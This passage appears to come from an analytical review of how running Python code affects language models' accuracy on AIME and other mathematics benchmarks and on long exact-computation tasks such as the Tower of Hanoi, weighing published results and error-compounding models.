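| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | Low | 50.4 | 72.9 | 22.5 | 45% |
| | Medium | 80.0 | 91.6 | 11.6 | 58% |
| | High | 92.5 | 97.9 | 5.4 | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2024 | Low | 42.1 | 61.2 | 19.1 | 33% |
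| | Medium | 80.0 | 86.0 | 6.0 | 30% |
| | High | 92.1 | 96.0 | 3.9 | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2025 | Low | 37.1 | 57.5 | 20.4 | 32% |
| | Medium | 72.1 | 90.4 | 18.3 | 66% |
| | High | 91.7 | 98.7 | 7.0 | 84% |

The point gain fell with each increase in reasoning effort, averaging 20.3 points at low effort, about 11 at medium and 4.3 at high. Across both models and both exams, the share of prose errors that tools removed rose from 38% at low effort to 50% at medium and 61% at high.

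The rising share of mistakes that Python removes matters more for deciding whether long reasoning replaces Python. If extra reasoning mainly fixed the mistakes that Python would have fixed, Python would remove a smaller share of those that remained. Between low and high effort, the share fell only for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2024, and most of that drop came at high effort, where the share is based on very few answers.

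On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b got 49.6% of answers wrong when reasoning in prose at low effort. Adding Python reduced the error rate to 27.1%, raising the effort to high reduced it to 7.5%, and doing both reduced it to 2.1%. Python therefore removed about 45% of the errors at low effort and 72% at high effort. Longer reasoning probably helps the model set up the problem, which makes its programs more useful.

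The effort setting changes how the model uses Python as well as how it reasons in prose. A model that reasons for longer may plan its programs better or run more of them, so the rising share doesn't mean that all the errors left after long reasoning are miscalculations.

In all eight possible comparisons, moving up one effort level in prose raised accuracy more than adding tools did. The closest was gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, where going from medium to high effort added 12.5 points and adding tools at medium effort added 11.6. But extra reasoning takes a lot of compute. The smaller gpt-oss model averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem, and Python at medium effort may reach nearly the same accuracy with less compute.

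### Loops, equations and missing arguments

Many AIME questions are easy to attack with a program because their answers are small whole numbers. The first question of AIME 2025 asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. A program can try one base after another:

```
answer = 0
for b in range(10, 1000):
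    if (9*b + 7) % (b + 7) == 0:
        answer += b
```

The loop finds 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. A contestant would be more likely to notice that

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

so b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, which gives the same two bases. This argument also proves that there are no others, whereas the loop says nothing about bases above 999.

Python can also take over the algebra. Another AIME 2025 problem rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° anticlockwise about the origin and asks where the two curves cross in the fourth quadrant. The y-coordinate has the form (a − √b)/c, and the answer is a + b + c. A point (x, y) lies on the rotated curve if undoing the rotation puts it back on the original, which means that

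(y − √3x)/2 = ((x + √3y)/2)² − 4

A program can pass this equation and y = x² − 4 to SymPy and pick the solution with positive x and negative y. Without a computer, the trick is to see that the curves are mirror images in the line y = −√3x, and that the crossing point lies on that line. This leaves a quadratic equation,

x² + √3x − 4 = 0

which gives y = (3 − √57)/2 and an answer of 62. The program needs only the rotation formula, so it avoids both the trick and the algebra that follows.

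In LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.5 on AIME 2025*, the model makes an algebra error on one problem and answers 143 instead of 62. SymPy would prevent such an error if the model wrote the equations correctly.

A model can also work out an answer in prose and use Python to check it. The gpt-oss models are well equipped for this because their Python tool keeps variables from one program to the next. A model could store the two bases from the first example and test them separately later. However, the developers' scores don't separate searching, solving equations and checking, so we can't tell from them which contributes most.

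Human contestants on the AIME can't use calculators, and the exam partly tests whether they can find a short argument. A Python loop that finds the answer earns the same point without that argument. AIME with Python is therefore a different and often easier test of mathematical reasoning, and part of the accuracy gain comes from skipping work the exam was meant to measure.

### Harder tests that don't isolate Python

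Harder tests leave more room for a gain, but their published results rarely include two scores that differ only in whether the model could use Python. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with "search and code execution" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. The 8.3-point gain can't all be credited to Python, because a web search can supply facts that the model doesn't know.

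OpenAI found that its models sometimes came across exact answers to test questions while browsing. It blocked some websites and had another model monitor each attempt, counting suspicious ones as wrong. These precautions deal with copied answers, but they don't separate the effect of legitimate searching from the effect of code.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In August 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 26.3% for GPT-5, 15.8% for o3 and 15.4% for o4-mini, all "with python tool only". It gave no scores without Python, so these results do not show how Python affected accuracy.

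The test also involves code, because Epoch AI requires each model to submit a Python function that returns the answer. A model could therefore have that function do its last calculation, much as in basic PoT, even if it had no interpreter while reasoning. A prose baseline would need a different way of submitting answers. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the hardest problems in the set, the three systems tested by hand had web search and code execution.

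In 2025, models still had room to improve on two other competitions, but neither has a confirmed pair of scores for the same model with and without Python. On MathArena Apex, a collection of difficult contest problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.4% and no other model in Google DeepMind's table exceeded 1.6%, but the table has no scores with code. On HMMT 2025, a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT, OpenAI reports 93.3% for GPT-5 without tools. The website AI Stats lists 97% for the same model and competition without stating whether the model used Python. If it did, the gain would be nearly 4 points, but the higher score could also come from another run without Python.

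### A vanishing gain or an easy exam

The gain from Python on AIME-level problems has become small. Python raised gpt-oss-120b's score on AIME 2025 by 22.5 points at low reasoning effort but by only 5.4 at high effort. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 99.79% on the same exam without tools, so Python could add at most 0.21 points.

The score may be too high, however. Anthropic suspects that the model saw some of the problems during training, and refers readers to the system card for its earlier model Opus 4.5, which describes how hard it was to remove test material from the training data. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need to calculate or search for it, so contamination could make Python look unnecessary on AIME 2025 when it would still help on new problems of the same difficulty.

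The other interpretation is that AIME is too easy to show how much Python can help these models. Using Python eliminated 72% to 100% of the errors that models made with prose reasoning on AIME 2025, even for the models that made the fewest. Earlier, GPT-4 with PoT had similarly gained only a few percentage points on GSM8K while eliminating a large share of its errors.

Humanity's Last Exam, where scores have more room to improve, provides some support for this. In OpenAI's results, the gain from tools didn't shrink as the gpt-oss models reasoned for longer. It was 3.9 points at low effort and 4.1 at high effort for gpt-oss-120b, and 2.1 and 6.4 for gpt-oss-20b. The tools may have included the browser, so this is only indirect evidence about Python.

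Codeforces, a programming competition, uses a rating with no upper limit, so a ceiling can't hide a gain. Access to a terminal, where a model can run programs, changed the ratings of the gpt-oss models as follows:

| Effort | Change for gpt-oss-120b | Change for gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +58 | −115 |
| Medium | +160 | +66 |
| High | +159 | +286 |

Longer reasoning made the terminal more useful on Codeforces, or at least no less useful. The comparison with mathematics is loose, because the answer to a Codeforces problem is itself a program, which the model can test directly in the terminal. But these results are evidence that longer reasoning does not always reduce the gain from running code.

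The most relevant harder test is a set of competition problems that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose because Python is useful but not sufficient for solving them. The results differ for the two models that also appear in the AIME table. Code raised o4-mini's score by 19.3 points and removed 35% of its errors, compared with a 6.8-point gain on AIME 2025, as one would expect if AIME was too easy to show most of the benefit. But GPT-5 gained only 4.4 points, which removed 14% of its errors, so the extra room for improvement didn't produce a larger gain.

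GPT-5's result is a reason not to assume that Python would remove 90% of the errors on any harder test just because it did so on AIME. The model's remaining mistakes on those problems may occur because it misses an idea that calculation or search cannot supply. The way the problems were selected makes this more likely than usual.

This evidence supports calling Python's point gain on AIME "vanishing", but not its usefulness for competition mathematics in general. The effort experiment gives little evidence that long reasoning fixes the errors that Python would fix. How much Python still adds on harder problems seems to depend on the model and on whether a program can do the difficult part.

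### No matched pairs for the models of 2026

No one appears to have published scores both with and without Python on the same competition mathematics for any model released in 2026. Anthropic reports only a score without tools for Opus 4.6 on AIME 2025. Tong and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with and without Python, but on algorithmic tasks.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tests newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on AIME 2026 at several effort levels, with ten attempts at each of the 30 problems. It doesn't vary whether the models can run code, so it can't isolate the effect of Python on accuracy.

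Independent researchers could add a Python condition, though they would have to set up the tool carefully. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026), an attempt to run gpt-oss with tools outside OpenAI, found that in programming tasks gpt-oss-120b called file-editing and similar tools from its training even when the prompt hadn't defined them. If a model did the same with Python when solving a mathematics problem in prose, it might waste part of the attempt on calls that return nothing. That would lower the prose score and make the gain from Python look larger than it is.

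A useful comparison would therefore need to record failed tool calls as well as scores. It would also need to use problems newer and harder than those in AIME 2025, switch off web search, and make several attempts at each problem. Running it at more than one effort level would show whether the pattern in the gpt-oss results holds for stronger models.

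## Long exact computations by reasoning-trained models

Python can no longer raise the strongest models' AIME scores much, because they solve nearly every question without it. Other tasks can be made harder as needed. A researcher can add disks to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle or numbers to a sum until a model fails when reasoning in prose, then test whether it can still solve the problem with code.

### How small errors add up

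Suppose a model has to carry out n steps and gets each one right with probability p, whatever happens in the others. If a single mistake spoils the answer, then

chance of a correct answer = pⁿ

In Chen and colleagues' example, a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has a 0.5% chance of getting 50 additions all right. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but a long enough task still makes a mistake likely. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, considers a model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right. Its chance of making no mistake over 10,000 tokens is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or just under 37%. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 single-digit products, before the carrying and adding. A model that got 99.99% of those products right would get most such multiplications wrong, whereas Python does each one in a single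 line of code.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model can complete with a success rate of s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete tasks of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99.9% accuracy, the limit is about 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is about 6,931. A test with short questions would hardly distinguish the last two accuracy levels, even though the more accurate model can handle tasks ten times as long.

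The gain from code can vanish on one test and be large on another because it depends on the number of steps. If a model writes a working program with probability q and gets each of n steps right in prose with probability p, the gain is q − pⁿ. With q at 98% and p at 99.99%, code lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point on a 100-step task and raises it by 61 points on a 10,000-step task.

Real models don't fit the formula exactly. They can correct their own mistakes, so the formula underestimates their accuracy. A model that makes a mistake in 10% of its steps but catches 99% of those mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and would get Chen and colleagues' 50 additions right 95% of the time. Mistakes can also cluster. Suppose a model misreads the rules in one attempt out of ten and gets every step wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average step accuracy is 90%, yet it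 completes 50 steps correctly 90% of the time, not the 0.5% the formula gives. If the error rate rises as the work gets longer, however, an estimate based on the early steps will be too high.

### Counting the steps

Sinha and colleagues measured how long a task models can carry out when they don't have to plan anything. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99, then a list of words whose numbers it had to add up. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −5 and "river" is 40, the answer for those three words is 47.

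In one experiment, models received one word per turn and had to give the new running total without writing out any reasoning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so its error rate must have risen.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. Models then made more mistakes of their own, an effect they call "self-conditioning". Larger models were still affected, but the reasoning-trained Qwen3 models were not, even when every earlier total was wrong. Self-conditioning can't cause a model's first mistake in a run, though, because the model has not yet seen any mistakes of its own. It matters more in tasks where the model can still recover after a mistake.

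In another experiment, models got the whole list at once and could reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model added correctly at least 80% of the time. The last four columns of the table give the values that the simple formula implies if the error rate is constant.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate | Implied accuracy, 100 steps (%) | 1,000 steps (%) | 10,000 steps (%) |
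|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 | 99 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 | 95 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 | 94 | 56 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 83 | 16 | 0 |

On a sum of 100 numbers, an interpreter could add at most about 1 point to GPT-5's accuracy and 17 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On a sum of 10,000 numbers, it could add more than 60 points to either. Better models can therefore handle longer sums before code starts to matter, and the models of 2026 can presumably handle even longer ones.

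Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that addition is a relatively easy test, because a model can add the numbers in groups instead of keeping a running total. They also found that majority voting only slightly increased the length of the tasks models could complete, probably for the same reason that it did little for prose chain-of-thought on FinQA.

### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the best-known test of this kind. It gave reasoning-trained models four puzzles whose length the researchers could increase. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length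 of the shortest solution.

Every model tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small puzzles but none of the large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks and almost none with nine. Near the collapse, the models also began to reason for less time, although they had tokens left.

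Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same size as before. Since the models had the method, their remaining mistakes should mostly be execution errors. The same experiment on Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers must swap sides, is harder to interpret because the supplied algorithm was a search that tries moves and backtracks. Carrying it out by hand can take many more steps than the solution itself.

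The size of the puzzle seems to affect how reliably a model makes each move. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. If half of the attempts had gone wrong by move 50, a constant error rate per move would predict about 65% accuracy on the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect there. It also sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

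### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the models might have been running out of tokens. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, and Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens per attempt. The table shows the length of the list of moves and how often a model would complete it at two constant levels of accuracy per move.

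| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Success at 99.9% per move (%) | At 99.99% per move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7 | 66 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 | 3.8 |

The limit rules out full solutions for 13 or more disks, but it can't explain why accuracy collapses at eight. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit, citing one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early alone would leave an unfinished list of correct moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves well before the end.

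Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the previous one had reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks, so shortening the output wasn't enough. However, the test involves more than execution, because a model that starts in the middle of a solution has to work out again where it is in the plan. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved back and forth without making progress.

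Lawsen also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actor-agent pairs have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three people, this is impossible for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted every such attempt as a failure. They dropped these puzzles from their revised version but pointed out that models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

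When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. A larger boat probably allows a simple pattern of crossings that the model can repeat, while a smaller one leaves few valid routes. The number of steps alone is therefore not enough to predict how far a model will get in prose.

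### Programs for the same puzzles

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. In Python, such a program can be this short:

```
def move(n, start, spare, end):
    if n > 0:
        move(n-1, start, spare=end, end=spare)
        print(n, start, end)
        move(n-1, spare, start, end)
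move(15, 0, 1, 2)
```

To solve a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the program moves the top 14 disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, then moves the 14 back on top of it. It moves the 14 the same way, and so on down to one disk. The program is about 100 tokens long, compared with more than 300,000 for the list of moves, and solving a larger puzzle only requires changing the number of disks.

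Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) compared prose, simulated code and code run by Python more fully in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*. They tested two reasoning-trained models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Thinking, alongside their ordinary counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. The next table combines their results on the Tower of Hanoi and the block-stacking puzzle Blocks World at sizes 9, 11 and 13, with five attempts at each.

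| Model | Hanoi: prose | Simulated code | Python | Blocks World: prose | Simulated code | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 15/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 3/15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 15/15 | 0/15 | 4/15 | 15/15 |
| Qwen3 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 15/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 6/15 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 0/15 | 0/15 | 15/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 15/15 |

On the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy gain came from running the program, as it had on Tong and colleagues' algorithmic tasks. On Blocks World, Python helped the reasoning-trained models far more than the ordinary ones. Models trained to reason at length still seem to have needed the interpreter on these puzzles, but the training seems to have helped them write programs that work.

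The table contains less evidence than it appears to. With Python, each model scored the same on a given puzzle at all six sizes, from 3 to 13. A program probably worked either at every size or at none, in which case each 15/15 reflects only five separate successes.

Two other results look wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4/5 with Python on River Crossing with 7 to 13 pairs, although Song and colleagues say they kept the original boat sizes, which make those puzzles impossible. No model solved Checker Jumping with Python at any size, although three checkers of each colour have only 140 possible arrangements, so a basic search would find the answer at once. The programs' output may not have matched what the grading code expected, or the models may have written bad programs.

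Shojaee and colleagues object to allowing tools because programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They compare this to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, instead blame the collapse on testing models with text alone. Shojaee and colleagues' objection is fair if the aim is to measure reasoning. The gain in accuracy is still real, but on a textbook puzzle it may not carry over to a long task for which the model has to invent the program.

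### Permutation puzzles in 2026

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on puzzles that require finding a sequence of moves, from a few allowed operations, that puts a row of items into a given order. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 42% when the models reasoned in prose and from 76% to 94% when they used tools. If these ranges cover the same models, tools raised every model's accuracy by at least 34 points and cut its errors by at least 59%.

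Here, too, accuracy in prose fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. GPT-4o, an older model without training in long reasoning, solved 78% of puzzles that need 10 steps. If every further 10 steps had cost it the same proportion, it would have solved 47% of those with 30 steps, but it solved 34%. Guo and colleagues therefore let the error rate grow with each step:

error rate at step d = ε₀ + g·d

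Their figures for GPT-4o imply an initial error rate ε₀ of about 2%, rising by g = 0.1 percentage points per step to 5% by step 30. The error rates over 30 steps sum to 1.065, and e^−1.065 is 34%, which matches the observed accuracy. This match isn't independent evidence for the formula, because they chose ε₀ and g to fit the accuracy curve.

They explain the growth by attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. As the reasoning gets longer, attention spreads over more of it and the model loses track of the current state. They estimate that the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to the key tokens, but did not measure this.

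Besides keeping track, a model has to find the sequence in these puzzles, and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with length. A program can try them all in under a tenth of a second, so some of the gain from tools must come from search. The need to search could also explain why accuracy in prose falls so quickly.

In the plain-language summary of *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that accuracy collapses beyond roughly 19 to 31 steps and that harder training doesn't fix it. Their evidence on training is that fine-tuning on solutions of the best length added 0.9 points, which is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on these puzzles. GPT-5 kept a running sum for 2,176 steps in Sinha and colleagues' test, and several models got through about 100 moves of the Tower of Hanoi. The range of 19 to 31 steps seems specific to the puzzles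 and models Guo and colleagues tested, and another task would have a different limit.

### Solutions that don't fit in the budget

Even a model that never made a mistake would run out of tokens on a long enough task if it reasoned in prose. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) use this limit to prove that models can reach some solutions with code that they can't reach in prose. Suppose a model has to check every whole number up to 10 million. A loop takes a few dozen tokens to write, however high it counts. In prose, the model has to write out every check, which takes 100 million tokens at 10 tokens each.

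The proof concerns strategies, meaning ways of solving a problem, so two solutions that use the same algorithm count as one strategy. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of producing a solution that uses the strategy and takes at most B tokens. This total includes the prompt, everything the model writes, and everything that passes to and from the tool.

A model with an interpreter does not have to use it, so every strategy that is feasible in prose remains feasible. Some algorithms take more tokens to carry out in prose as the problem grows, while the program stays the same length. For any token budget that fits the program, a large enough problem will exceed the budget in prose. Code therefore makes at least one more strategy feasible.

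Lin and Xu claim this for any "non-trivial algorithmic problem class", but several of the premises fail in ordinary cases:

- **The data may be long.** One of their examples solves a system of equations with 1,000 unknowns in a single call. The system has a million coefficients, and if they are in the prompt, they count towards the budget with or without code. To multiply two 100-digit numbers, the model has to copy 200 digits into the program. That is far cheaper than 10,000 products, but the cost still grows with the numbers.
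- **The output may be long.** The Hanoi program for 15 disks prints more than 300,000 tokens. If the model has to read them, the solution breaks a budget of 64,000. Basic PoT avoids this by sending the output straight to the scorer.
- **The program may never finish.** Solving the puzzle with 64 disks takes no more tokens than with 15, but at a billion moves per second it would run for almost 600 years.
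- **Prose may have a shortcut.** A loop can add up the whole numbers to 10 million, but so can the formula n(n + 1)/2. The proof treats this as a different strategy, so it doesn't show that the answer itself is out of reach.

Having "some chance" of writing the right program is also a low bar. The proof shows that a solution is possible, but not how often a model will find it.

Lin and Xu give a separate proof that doesn't depend on a budget. They imagine a tool that returns a random string of m bits, which a model without the tool would have a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of guessing. The proof is sound, but a Python interpreter isn't such a tool, because everything it computes follows known rules. A model could in principle work out the same results in prose, given enough tokens and no mistakes.

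In the puzzle experiments, the models made mistakes long before they ran out of tokens, so a larger budget wouldn't have been enough. The list of moves for nine disks takes about 5,100 tokens, which fits within the output limit of every model that Song and colleagues tested, yet all 20 attempts in prose failed.

Lin and Xu also compared Qwen3-8B reasoning in prose with a version they trained to use Python. They used 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a mathematics dataset, and counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was right. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the Python version and 1.8% only by the prose version, a net gain of 13.6 points for Python. The gain was still about 9 points on the problems Gemini 2.5 Pro rated as least suited to computation.

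Some of this gain may come from the extra training. Lin and Xu trained a prose version on the same problems, but they describe the prose model in this comparison only as Qwen3-8B, so it may not be the trained version. They also limited each attempt to 16,384 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer prose reasoning. If so, part of the gain would come from the budget effect that their proof describes, and a higher limit would reduce it.
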